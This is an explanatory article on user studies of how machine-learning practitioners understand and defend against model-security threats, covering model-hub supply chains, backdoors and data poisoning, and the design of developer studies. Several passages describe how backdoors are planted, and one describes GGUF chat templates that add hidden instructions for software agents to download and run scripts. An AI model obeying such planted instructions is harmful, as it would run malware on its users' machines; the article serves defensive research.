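# User studies of how machine-learning practitioners perceive and respond to model-security risks

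## Third-party models and the people who decide to use them

User studies of model security examine how machine-learning practitioners understand attacks on the models they work with, and what they do about them. A practitioner is anyone who builds, trains, adapts or deploys machine-learning models, whether professionally or as a student. Researchers interview and survey practitioners, give them code to review or programs to write, and read the code they publish. The work belongs partly to adversarial machine learning, which studies deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them, and partly to older research on how people cope with security warnings and tools.

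Training a large neural network takes a great deal of computing, so few practitioners build a model from nothing. They commonly download a pre-trained model, which someone else has already trained, and use or adapt it. They find it on a model hub, a public site where people share models. *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) compared eight hubs and sorted them by who may contribute. Anyone can publish on an open hub, a gated hub restricts contributions, and a commercial hub accepts only its owner's models. The largest of the eight, Hugging Face, is open and held 60,904 models at the time. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million models, over 18 million users and 200,000 companies, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), NVIDIA's announcement that it had agreed to buy the site.

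A model supply chain consists of all the outside parts a model depends on: the data, the weights (the numbers a network learns in training), the code, the software libraries and the sites that distribute them. A stranger may have tampered with any of these.

### One developer, from hub to deployment

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants to monitor a private road by reading licence plates automatically. The developer first chooses a model, usually by looking through benchmark leaderboards or recent papers, settling on an architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations that makes up a network) and finding an implementation online, from an official or unofficial source. At this stage the developer relies mostly on the uploader's account of how the model was made and how accurate it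 is, and on other users' downloads and likes.

People who download a model must also trust the hub and whoever controls the account behind the model's name. The name itself is weak evidence of who that is. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz describe a past weakness in Hugging Face's feature for loading models by name, which let attackers re-register names previously used by legitimate models.

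The developer also needs software to load the model, and that software depends on packages from other suppliers. Hugging Face's transformers library, a common choice, had 305 direct and indirect dependencies when Gao and colleagues counted them. Requests, a library that many Python programs use to fetch web pages, had 14. Python does not isolate these packages from each other, so a compromised one can read and change data anywhere in the program that imports it.

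The developer then loads the downloaded file, which turns it into a working model in memory. Some model files can run code when they are opened, including those in Pickle, a Python storage format that the PyTorch framework usually relies on to load models. Some repositories also include their own Python code, which the loading library will run if the developer has turned on a setting called "trust remote code". Gao and colleagues report that developers often set this permanently to "true" in their programs. Opening a model file in a way that lets it run its own code on the user's machine is called unsafe loading. Even a careful developer depends on the library to enforce the safeguard. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three flaws in another Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded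 it.

The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on pictures from the road in question. The architecture code and the starting weights still come from a stranger, and if other people took or labelled the pictures, the developer is trusting them too. Langford and colleagues observe that fine-tuning may nevertheless feel safe because it happens on the developer's own machine, with the developer's own data. At the end, the developer usually tests the model on pictures it has not seen and accepts it if it reads enough plates correctly.

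At deployment, the road's owner trusts the developer and, through the developer, everyone further up the chain. The chain can also grow if other people build on what the developer publishes. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the use of one sentiment-analysis model that a scanner had flagged for unsafe loading. They found 449 code repositories that referenced it, 24 models fine-tuned from it, and 82 Hugging Face applications that used it.

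### Where tampering can sit

In the licence-plate example, the attacker often uses the private road and does not want to leave a record. The attacker publishes a model that reads plates correctly unless there is a sticker beside the plate, in which case it reports a wrong number. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger, the input feature that activates it. None of the developer's test pictures shows the sticker, so testing does not reveal the backdoor.

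An attacker could cause this by tampering with the training data, which is called poisoning. The training set might include pictures of plates with the sticker, labeled with the wrong number, and the model would learn to connect the two. A developer who has the data could in principle look through it and find the odd pictures. Later techniques reviewed by Langford and colleagues make this harder, since some leave every label correct or conceal the trigger in the poisoned examples. A developer who downloads only the finished model can't inspect the training data at all.

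Tampered weights are even harder for a person to inspect, since they are a list of perhaps millions of numbers with no readable meaning. Concern about them goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first demonstration of backdoors made specifically for neural networks. The researchers acted as a dishonest supplier who trains a model on poisoned data and hands over only the trained model. Their detector for American traffic signs scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. It misclassified stop signs carrying a small yellow square as speed-limit signs about 90% of the time.

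Gu and colleagues then took the customer's role as well, and retrained the last layers of a backdoored model for American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained model got 74.9% of clean Swedish images right, compared with 72.7% for a model retrained from one without a backdoor, so a customer who compared the two on ordinary images would have preferred the backdoored one. On images with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other model scored 70.2%. The backdoor that survived retraining was fairly weak. When they strengthened it enough to reduce accuracy on triggered images to 45.1%, accuracy on clean images also dropped, to 68.3%, which an attentive customer might have noticed.

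A developer can check whether a model file is the one its publisher released. Many publishers list a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, that anyone can recompute after downloading. Comparing the two hashes can reveal that someone swapped the file on the server or in transit, but not that it already contained a backdoor when the publisher computed the hash.

Malicious code that runs when a model is loaded is a different kind of danger, because it targets the developer's computer and may leave the model's predictions unaffected. It also gives the developer more to check, including the file's format, any scripts that come with it, the loading settings and any scanner warnings. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the model's weights without executable code. These checks don't require any understanding of neural networks, but the developer has to make them before opening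 the file.

Finally, a backdoor can be hidden in the code that defines the model's structure, where it is called an architectural backdoor. Langford and colleagues built theirs from ordinary network operations with no learned parameters. Discarding the downloaded weights and training from scratch would remove a backdoor in the weights, but these keep working. In principle, developers can see an architectural backdoor by reading the code, but it is hard to know what the code should contain. For example, PyTorch's own hub has a version of ResNet18, a widely used image network, that differs from both the published design and a popular community version. Small oddities like these are normal, and developers seldom check them.

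### Documented incidents

Real attacks on the supply chain came at first mostly through software libraries. PyTorch warned everyone who had installed its nightly test version on Linux with Python's standard installer between 25 and 30 December 2022 that they had also received a compromised dependency, which ran a malicious program. Two compromised versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, appeared on the public index of Python packages on 24 March 2026, according to the company's heads (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The victims in both cases had installed the package they intended to, in the usual way.

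Two other incidents in 2026 depended much more on people's decisions. In May, a Hugging Face repository posed as Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released in April for removing personal information from text (The Hacker News, 2026). *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by HiddenLayer, the security company that found the impostor, reports that it copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords and other credentials. The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it. This apparent popularity might have reassured developers, but HiddenLayer thinks the figures were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in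 one of two machine-generated patterns. The number of real victims is therefore unknown.

Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (November 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. Together they had 2,428 downloads, though the number of people affected may be lower because one person can download a file several times. Two of the files carried a Windows trojan after the end of the model data, where loading programs never read it, so opening the file was harmless. But each file also had an altered chat template, the small program that prepares conversations for the model, which made the model begin its answers with a command. A user who copied and ran that command unpacked the trojan.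 The other three models targeted software agents, using templates that added hidden instructions to download and run a script. All five were disabled on Hugging Face by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of one still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

Five models in more than three million is a very small share, although the count covers only one file format. None of these incidents involved tampered weights or altered architecture code, perhaps because simpler methods still work. But a good backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

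### Why researchers study the people

Many defences against these dangers depend on a person to notice, check or refuse something. For example, users have to compare hashes and leave safe settings on. In their threat model, Langford and colleagues assume a developer who reads the architecture file for obvious violations, scans the downloaded weights and runs the model in an isolated environment. Experiments on models can't show whether developers do these things, so finding out requires studying developers.

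The 2017 work on BadNets gave an early hint that people may not check the third-party models they use. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection, with 39 models. One model, with 49 stars and 24 comments, had a published hash that did not match its file. This was a possible sign of tampering, but no comment mentioned it. The cause was probably innocent, and the researchers supposed that the owner had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 entries listed no hash. Some visitors may have noticed the mismatch without commenting, so the episode does not prove that nobody checked.

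In a more recent and larger-scale study, Nguyen and colleagues looked at 16,977 models that a public database had flagged as unsafe by January 2026 and found references to them in more than 5,000 open-source repositories. The recurring code patterns around those references showed no attempt to verify where a model came from. A flag marks a weakness, not necessarily an attack, and code alone doesn't show whether its writer missed the warning or read it and judged the risk acceptable.

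To find that out, researchers have to ask practitioners or watch them at work. Their studies put four questions:

- **Do practitioners know of the threat?** The licence-plate developer is unlikely to wonder about stickers without having heard that a model can contain a backdoor.
- **Do they worry about it?** A developer may know all about backdoors and still think that nobody would bother to attack a private road. Interviews and surveys are the usual way to learn about both knowledge and worry.
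- **Can they spot it?** Here researchers need a task with a known right answer, such as code in which they have planted a backdoor. Langford and colleagues ran one, and developers identified the suspicious components in 37% of cases.
- **Do they act on it?** Acting may mean checking a hash, picking a safer format or turning a model down. Programming experiments and public repositories give evidence of this that does not depend on what people say about themselves.

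The remedy depends on where a developer falls short. Teaching may help people who have never heard of backdoors, but it will do much less for a developer who knows and worries about them yet cannot spot one in two hundred lines of ordinary-looking code. In that case, tools or the model hub have to do the checking.

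## How a security study of practitioners is designed

Researchers designing a security study of practitioners have to decide whom to recruit, what to tell them, what to have them do and what to record. Most of the evidence on how these decisions affect the results comes from studies of ordinary software developers, and much of it from a single task. Starting in 2017, researchers at the University of Bonn asked students, freelancers and company staff to write the part of a website that registers new users and saves their passwords. A secure program saves only a hash of each password, preferably mixed with a random string called a salt, so that someone who steals the database cannot simply read the passwords. The task does not involve machine learning, but as with loading a stranger's model, everything works even if the developer never thinks about security.

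### Whom to recruit

Students are a common choice because universities can reach them cheaply, though even they are hard to recruit. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, offered 100 euros for up to eight hours' work and recruited 40 of their university's 1,600 computer science students. Professionals are even harder to recruit. Kaur, Amft and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies*, emailed 76,978 developers with apps in the Google Play store and received 103 usable answers. Companies can also refuse on their employees' behalf. When Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, approached two multinationals for interviews, both declined after internal risk assessments. The 15 people they interviewed all worked at companies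 with fewer than 200 employees.

Whether students can stand in for professionals depends on what the researchers want to know. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* that company developers stored passwords more securely than students or freelancers. But in all three groups, behaviour changed when participants were not asked for security. Students and company developers both did better with Spring, a programming framework with built-in password protection, than with a framework that required them to write their own. The authors conclude that students are suitable for relative questions, such as which of two tools leads to safer code. A student sample is a poor basis for estimating how many professionals would make a given mistake.

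Other evidence suggests that experience matters more than whether participants are students. Acar and colleagues gave security tasks to 307 GitHub users. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, being a student or a professional made no measurable difference to the security of the code, but experience with the programming language did.

Programming experience may also be a poor guide to machine-learning experience. Kaur and colleagues surveyed 706 people from six sources. The students had an average of 2.1 years of professional experience, compared with 11.0 for the Google Play developers. Yet the students gave the highest ratings of their own skill in data and machine learning, and the Google Play developers gave the lowest. These ratings are self-reported, but they suggest that people with long software careers do not necessarily know much about models.

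For small studies with demanding tasks, Kaur and colleagues recommend Upwork, a freelancing site where researchers can read candidates' profiles and work histories before recruiting them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) recruited machine-learning practitioners there for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, paying $89 for each 90-minute interview. For large surveys, Kaur and colleagues suggest Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where thousands of people do small paid jobs, but only with a programming skills test. Their own first attempt there produced many invalid and suspiciously similar answers, probably from people with several accounts, so they had to repeat it.

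### Checking that participants can program

People who say they can program often cannot, or mean something else by it, such as using Excel. In one survey about security warnings, the Bonn researchers hired 129 self-described programmers through Qualtrics, a survey company, and showed them a few lines of code that print "hello world" backwards. Only 33 correctly identified the output.

Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), in *Do you really code?*, tested 16 screening questions on 50 people they knew were programmers and 100 they assumed were not. They then gave them to 52 users of Clickworker, a site for small paid jobs, who had listed programming as a skill. Of these users, 42% got fewer answers right than the lowest-scoring known programmer.

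The researchers also asked 47 non-programmers to cheat, letting them search the internet and paying them two euros for each correct answer. This made some promising questions unreliable. Only 33% of the original non-programmers had picked the right description of a compiler, but 76% of the paid group did. Questions that required reading code were harder to cheat on. Correct answers about the backwards "hello world" program rose from 7% to 25%. A trap question listing invented programming languages failed because few non-programmers claimed to know them. Danilova and colleagues recommend six of the questions, four of them with time limits of 30 or 60 seconds to make searching harder.

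A programming test only shows that someone can program. Mink and colleagues needed people who had worked on predictive models in a company, so they asked applicants to describe that work in writing and read the answers themselves. Even so, two of the 23 people they invited turned out during the interview to lack the required experience.

### Whether to mention security

Studies of ordinary computer users had found no significant difference between participants who knew the study was about security and those who did not, but the difference is large among developers. In a 2018 experiment with 40 students, Naiakshina and colleagues told half of them to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use. Of the 20 students asked for security, 14 attempted it and 12 achieved at least a basic level. Two of the other 20 attempted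 it, and neither succeeded.

Two later studies repeated the comparison with freelancers. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up company and hired freelancers for what looked like an ordinary job. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, told freelancers that they were taking part in a study.

| Participants | Secure code when asked for security | Secure code when not asked |
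|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers hired by the invented company (first submission) | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

Priming means changing participants' behaviour by letting them know that a study concerns security. These experiments primed participants with a direct instruction, so they do not show how much effect a hint would have, such as the word "security" in an advertisement. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) describes a test of a gentler intervention, in which developers wrote a specification for the program. They believed they were storing passwords correctly, but their scores fell short of best practice, though some recognised the threats once they had time to reflect. Results from primed participants are therefore best read as showing what people can do when reminded,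 which may be much more than they do on an ordinary working day.

Interviewers have the same problem and deal with it mainly through the order of their questions. Mink and colleagues did not mention security when recruiting, and they began interviews with participants' backgrounds and current projects to see whether anyone would bring it up. They then asked about security in general and finally about attacks on models, checking what participants knew before giving a definition. Bieringer and colleagues waited until after the interview to give participants a questionnaire that named specific attacks. Withholding a study's purpose from participants also raises ethical questions.

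### How realistic the task must be

Of the 28 students in the password experiment who did not produce a secure solution, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. The invented company was a way to test whether this was true or an excuse.

Making the company believable took some work. The first freelancer in a pilot received the students' task, a social network for a university, and took it for homework. Naiakshina and colleagues then changed the product to a site for sharing sports photographs, built web pages for the company and wrote a script to answer freelancers' questions consistently. One participant still suspected a study because the task description was too detailed for a normal job, and the researchers left that person out of the statistics. Another thought the job might be a test before bigger ones, but on the whole the freelancers seem to have taken the work seriously.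 Even so, most of those who weren't asked for security left it out of their first submission, which makes the students' explanation less convincing.

The open replication produced similar figures, and the Bonn researchers concluded that studies of this kind need not deceive freelancers. But both freelancer studies were small, and they differed in other ways: in the second, freelancers applied for the work themselves, and some used a different framework. A moderate effect of the deception could therefore have gone unnoticed. Deception may also matter more in a study of malicious model files, because participants who know they are in an experiment may assume that nothing in it can harm them.

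Realistic programming tasks are also long. The students took about five hours on average, which makes large samples expensive. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues instead asked 44 freelancers to review a finished piece of insecure code. This took less time and gave similar results on security awareness and the effect of priming. But in *Write, Read, or Fix?*, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024) had Python programmers do two encryption tasks by writing code, finding the problems in existing code or repairing it, and found that reading and repairing worked less well as study methods than writing. The disagreement probably reflects different aims, since a person can notice that a password is unprotected without discovering how awkward an encryption library is to use. The objection to reading mostly does not apply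 to a study of whether developers notice a backdoor in someone else's architecture code, because reading is what that study examines.

### What to record

Participants tend to describe their behaviour as more secure than it is. Of the 14 primed students who believed they had stored the passwords securely, nine said they would have done so without being asked, but only two of the 20 students who were not asked tried to. Similarly, 30 freelancers said that they store passwords securely without instructions, but 14 of them had just submitted a first version that did not.

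Finished code is better evidence of behaviour, but it doesn't show why developers wrote it that way. All 20 unprimed students handed in insecure programs. When the researchers asked them why, eight turned out not to know that passwords need hashing and salting, three said that getting the program to work mattered more, and two said that security was not part of the task. These explanations may not be fully reliable, because a student embarrassed at not knowing could claim to have made a deliberate choice.

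Records of the work in progress can fill some of the gap. The laboratory computers saved every version of the code that a student compiled, which is how the researchers found the two abandoned attempts at security. Participants' choices can also reveal behavior that few people would report in an interview, such as avoiding jobs that mention security. When the invented company offered 100 euros for the job, 12 of 18 freelancers accepted if the description left out security, but only 11 of 31 accepted if it asked for secure storage.

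Researchers often turn behaviour into a rating. The Bonn group scored each program from 0 to 7 on criteria such as the hashing method and the salt, and in the freelancer study three of its researchers independently checked every program. In a code review with planted backdoors, the obvious measure is the detection rate, the share of backdoors that participants find. But a participant who marks every line as malicious will find every backdoor, so the detection rate means little without a count of false suspicions, in which participants mark harmless code as malicious.

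### How researchers analyse interviews

An interview study produces many hours of conversation; Mink and colleagues had almost 28. Researchers condense the transcripts by coding them, which here means attaching short labels to passages. For example, "our security people deal with that" might be coded as "responsibility lies elsewhere". The researchers then group related codes into broader themes. Bieringer and colleagues also coded participants' drawings of their machine-learning systems.

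Two people may code the same passage differently, so many teams have at least two coders work separately and then calculate their agreement. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each apply a code to 20 of 100 passages and agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on about 68 by chance alone, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or roughly 0.69. The Bonn researchers treat anything above 0.75 as good, and reached 0.78 with the students' written answers and 0.91 with the freelancers' answers and chats. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.961 for a survey about AI coding assistants, but the team calculated it after discussing and resolving their disagreements, so readers can infer little from it about how clear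 the codes were to begin with.

Mink and colleagues deliberately reported no agreement score. They wanted to learn what keeps practitioners from defending their models, not to count how often each obstacle came up, and they worried that pressure to agree would oversimplify what people had said. Two authors coded each transcript and met to settle every difference, most of which arose because one of them had missed a remark. Omitting the score is reasonable in a study that claims only that certain obstacles exist, but not in one that reports the percentage of practitioners who face them.

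Interviewers usually stop recruiting at saturation, when further interviews raise no new topics. Bieringer and colleagues heard no new topics after the eighth interview and stopped at 15. But saturation only applies to the kind of people interviewed. Staff at the two multinationals that refused might have raised topics that never come up in a start-up.

### What a confidence interval says about a small sample

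A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. The interval can be wide when a group has only 20 people. None of the 20 unprimed students stored passwords securely, but the exact interval extends to about 17%, so as many as one in six similar students might have done so.

Comparisons between groups are less certain still. Among the primed students, 14 attempted security and 6 did not, while among the unprimed students 2 did and 18 did not, so priming multiplied the odds of attempting security by 21. Naiakshina and colleagues used a slightly different method of estimation and put this odds ratio at 19.02, with an interval from 3.10 to 219.79. The whole interval lies well above 1, the ratio that would mean priming made no difference. There is therefore little doubt that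 priming works, but the interval is too wide to show whether it triples the odds or multiplies them by 200.

An interval that includes 1 leaves open whether the groups differ, though it is easily misread as proof that they don't. In the same study, 15 of the 20 students using Spring produced a working program, against 11 of the 20 using the other framework. The odds ratio was 2.40, with an interval from 0.54 to 11.93, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage for Spring to a large advantage. The researchers calculated a statistical power of 0.17, so an experiment of this size would detect such a difference only about one time in six.

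The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, not for the fact that all 40 participants attended the same university.

### Answers written by chatbots

Time limits helped Danilova and colleagues because the people they paid to cheat had to search for each answer. A chatbot can answer the same questions in seconds. As one response, *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) replaced the usual screening questions with small tasks and questions that applicants answered in their own words. This was sensible at the time, but chatbots now write convincing free-text answers too.

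Open questions in surveys have the same weakness. Oh and colleagues removed three of their 270 respondents for pasting unedited chatbot text into every open question. They identified them using two programs that classify text as human or machine-written. Three is probably an undercount, since respondents who reworded the text or used a chatbot for only some answers would have been harder to catch. Classifiers can also mistake stiff human writing for machine text, so removing people based only on the classifiers' results risks discarding genuine answers.

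Watching people work is more reliable. In a live interview, participants have to answer follow-up questions immediately. The Bonn laboratory's computers recorded the screen, the web history and everything participants copied and pasted. These methods cost more and limit the sample size, which widens the confidence intervals.

Researchers also have to decide when using an AI assistant counts as cheating. Many developers write code with one every day, so forbidding it makes a programming task less realistic. But if a study asks for opinions, a chatbot's answer is not evidence of what the participant thinks.

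### What each kind of study can show

| Kind of study | What it can show | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | How practitioners explain a threat, and what reasons they give for acting or not acting | Few participants, from companies willing to talk; percentages mean little |
| Survey | How common a belief or a reported habit is among the people sampled | Flattering self-reports, unqualified respondents, chatbot-written answers |
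| Code review with planted flaws | How often people find a known danger, and how often they suspect harmless code | The request for a review may make people more alert than usual |
| Programming experiment | What people do with a tool or warning, and whether changing it changes their code | Long tasks and small samples, so wide confidence intervals |
| Field study with a concealed purpose | What people do when they believe the work is real | Expensive and ethically delicate; researchers see little of how people worked |
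| Analysis of public repositories | What large numbers of developers did with no researcher present | No record of what they knew or intended; private code is missing |

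## Interviews: how practitioners explain attacks on their models

Three interview studies published between 2020 and 2023 established the common view that few companies defended their models against attacks and that many of the people who built the models knew little about the attacks. In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers asked similar questions of people who build products on large generative models. Some of these products are agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by itself.

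### What companies feared in 2020

The earliest of the three studies came from Microsoft. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, of which 18 had more than 1,000 employees and none were start-ups. At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to whoever was responsible for securing its systems, sometimes the same person. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, and 12 more were in fields such as healthcare, government and banking, where people have reason to think about attackers.

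Even in this group, only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about defences, three said they secured their machine-learning systems. The other 22 did not, and said they lacked the right tools. The paper's introduction puts the number without tools at 25 of 28, apparently by including three government organisations that gave no usable answer. All 28 considered the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

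The researchers then went through a published list of attacks and asked each organisation which one would affect it most.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by sending it queries and collecting the answers | 6 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs private data from a model's answers | 4 |
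| Backdoored model | Hides behaviour that a trigger switches on | 4 |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (also called evasion) | Alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong | 2 |
| Supply-chain attack, exploited software dependency and three others | Various | 0 |

These counts are rough. They add up to 29, although each organisation was supposed to choose only one attack. Poisoning may have ranked first because of one famous case, Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that people manipulated into making discriminatory remarks on Twitter in 2016. One financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its fears about its own recommendations.

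Nobody chose an attack on the supply chain, but the researchers did not record second choices, so some participants may still have worried about one. Some categories on the list also overlapped. Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrated "backdoored ML" and "attacking the ML supply chain" with the same research paper, so someone worried about a backdoor in a downloaded model could have chosen either.

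Interviewees also put a good deal of trust in suppliers. Many security analysts expected the algorithms in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, three popular frameworks for building models, to be secure against these attacks already. The researchers suppose the analysts were used to ordinary software, where they could assume a large company had tested its libraries thoroughly. One organisation that rented machine learning from a cloud provider expected the provider to deal with the attacks. Only two of the 28 organisations used neither a framework nor a service of this kind to build their systems.

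Siva Kumar and colleagues compared all this with the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine that builds security checks into each stage of writing software. Microsoft developed it after 2001, when a worm called Code Red exploited an error in a single line of the company's web-server code. The researchers went through the stages and looked for a machine-learning equivalent of each check:

- **While writing software**, developers can consult a public catalogue of known attacks, follow rules for secure coding and run tools that scan their code for mistakes. Machine-learning developers had little guidance of this kind, and few tools that could find a weakness without running the model.
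- **Before release**, an independent team tries to break in, which is called red teaming. The researchers knew of only one company, Facebook, that had a red team for AI.
- **After an attack**, responders can look up a numbered record of the weakness and a score for its severity. Flaws in models had no comparable system.

In this scheme, developers can estimate how much damage an attack would do by thinking it through, but the researchers rely on red teams to judge how likely it is. Most organisations in 2020 therefore had no good way to find out how likely attacks on their models were.

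### Where practitioners draw the attacker

Bieringer and colleagues studied practitioners' mental models, the internal pictures of a system that people use to predict how it will behave. They probably conducted their 15 interviews in 2021. They give the dates as April to July 2019, but they also write that the interviews were held online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they found companies partly through a Forbes list from April 2021.

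The participants worked at European companies in fields from healthcare to retail, and they knew machine learning well. Nine of the 14 who returned the questionnaires had doctorates. They averaged 6.64 correct answers on an eight-question test of general machine-learning knowledge, compared with the 2.66 expected from guessing.

Each interview lasted about 40 minutes. Participants described a current project, drew its pipeline (the steps from collecting data to using the model) on a shared digital whiteboard, and marked where security problems could arise. The researchers then showed them short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference, and asked them to add any relevant attack in a different colour. The colours distinguished the problems participants had identified unprompted from the attacks they added after reading the descriptions.

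Drawings are useful because participants have to show where the attacker is. In the researchers' diagram, each attack is an arrow from the step the attacker controls to the step where the damage appears. Poisoning, for example, starts at the training data. A participant who drew it starting at the company's server would be thinking of a break-in, even if their spoken description sounded right. Omissions are also informative, as when one participant at a healthcare company drew the whole pipeline without any threats.

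The researchers kept their questionnaire about specific attacks until the end of the interview to avoid priming participants. By then the interview had explained three of the attacks, so participants had to remember how much they had known beforehand. To check whether participants exaggerated their knowledge, the researchers included two obscure terms. One was "neural trojans", which are similar to backdoors, and few participants knew it. Most had heard of the common attacks, but only one participant claimed to be familiar with any of them, specifically evasion.

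Bieringer and colleagues' best-known finding is that participants mixed up attacks on models with ordinary security problems. One began to explain evasion and ended up talking about "which keys we use". Another thought that membership inference would require someone to log in to the company's computer. A third said that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. Poisoned data can arrive as a normal upload from a legitimate user, and membership inference requires only the ability to query the model, so passwords and access controls do little against either. Still, participants did not treat attacks on models and ordinary security threats as the same thing. Many talked about data breaches but rarely mentioned membership inference alongside them.

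One participant's confusion about the word "backdoor" looks more reasonable now that attackers have reached users of PyTorch and LiteLLM through compromised Python packages. The participant thought of Python modules that were "somewhat wicked" and drew an arrow from the word to the modules. The researchers had meant a backdoor in a neural network, and they attribute the misunderstanding to the ambiguous term. Machine-learning security and conventional cybersecurity also overlap. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarises public comments on the security of AI agents for the American standards institute NIST. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, but that basic cybersecurity principles still apply if adapted. It was therefore reasonable for participants to think of ordinary protections, but a mistake to expect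 them to be enough.

The other main finding was that participants thought about the security of whole workflows, whereas academic research usually attacks one model in isolation. Eleven of the 15 participants described their project as a sequence of steps, six mentioned several models or pipelines, and five drew the machine learning as one part of a larger product. This view is often more realistic, because a later step or a human reviewer may catch a model's mistake, but it can also be too vague to be much use. When the interviewers asked one participant to specify a threat, the participant said it was "like everywhere".

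Some participants had partial protection without realising it. All thirteen who mentioned defences named at least one ordinary measure, such as encryption or passwords. Eight also mentioned something that would make an attack on the model harder, but they had often introduced it for another reason. Three, for instance, had people checking the system's work and did not think of this as security.

### Three barriers to defending a model

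By 2023 researchers had good reason to think defences were rare, but they knew less about why. To find out, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers on five continents, whose work ranged from valuing property to processing radar data. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. The researchers classified the obstacles as exposure, assessment and implementation.

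**Exposure** means coming across model security at all. Participants mostly learned what their projects, employers and courses required, which rarely included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. A data scientist who built a system for summarising contracts said they first heard of security problems in the model itself during the interview. Three participants had come across the subject at university. All three could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in detail. Others knew of it only from podcasts or social media, usually by chance. Research papers were the main detailed source, but one participant guessed that only about one practitioner in ten could read them.

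**Assessment** means working out whether one's own system is at risk. One engineer had heard of adversarial examples but wrongly believed that an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to use them. The company let outside users query its models over the internet, and attackers can construct adversarial examples by sending queries and studying the answers, so its models were exposed.

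Normal testing does not correct this kind of mistake. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break a new model. This is a good way to find odd inputs but is unlikely to uncover a carefully calculated attack. None of the 21 interviewees monitored their models for attacks after release.

Practitioners who know about the risk and would like to reduce it have trouble implementing defences. One engineer said that short project deadlines left "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". Another participant estimated that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and a data analyst thought that a bank would not accept this because it would lose money.

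Often nobody was clearly responsible for securing the models. Some participants said it was the security team's job, while others named the web developers or the company's owner. Several had no contact with their company's security specialists, and one described the two groups as living in different worlds.

The study shows that one person can face several obstacles at once, though not how common each obstacle is. Someone who overcomes the first by taking a course may still misjudge the risk, or judge it correctly but have no budget.

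### Poisoning, backdoors and other people's models

Poisoning is especially hard to deal with when teams work separately. One team collects the tampered data, a second creates the backdoor by training the model on it, and the wrong answers appear only after a third has put the model into use. Mink and colleagues found that these groups often knew little about each other's work. A data engineer could say little about what the models would need, and data scientists did not know what checks the data had been through. One said of the client's data, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train". Several participants considered such data internal and therefore safe, without knowing whether anyone had protected it.

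Two of Bieringer and colleagues' participants had thought about poisoning in practical terms. One worked on a product that let users upload images, and recognised that some might upload harmful ones, but was not concerned because the company had "not observed that much yet". The other said that the team would have to check the data by hand and did not blindly trust users' feedback. Both were considering data from their own users, and neither mentioned that someone might tamper with a public dataset before the company downloaded it.

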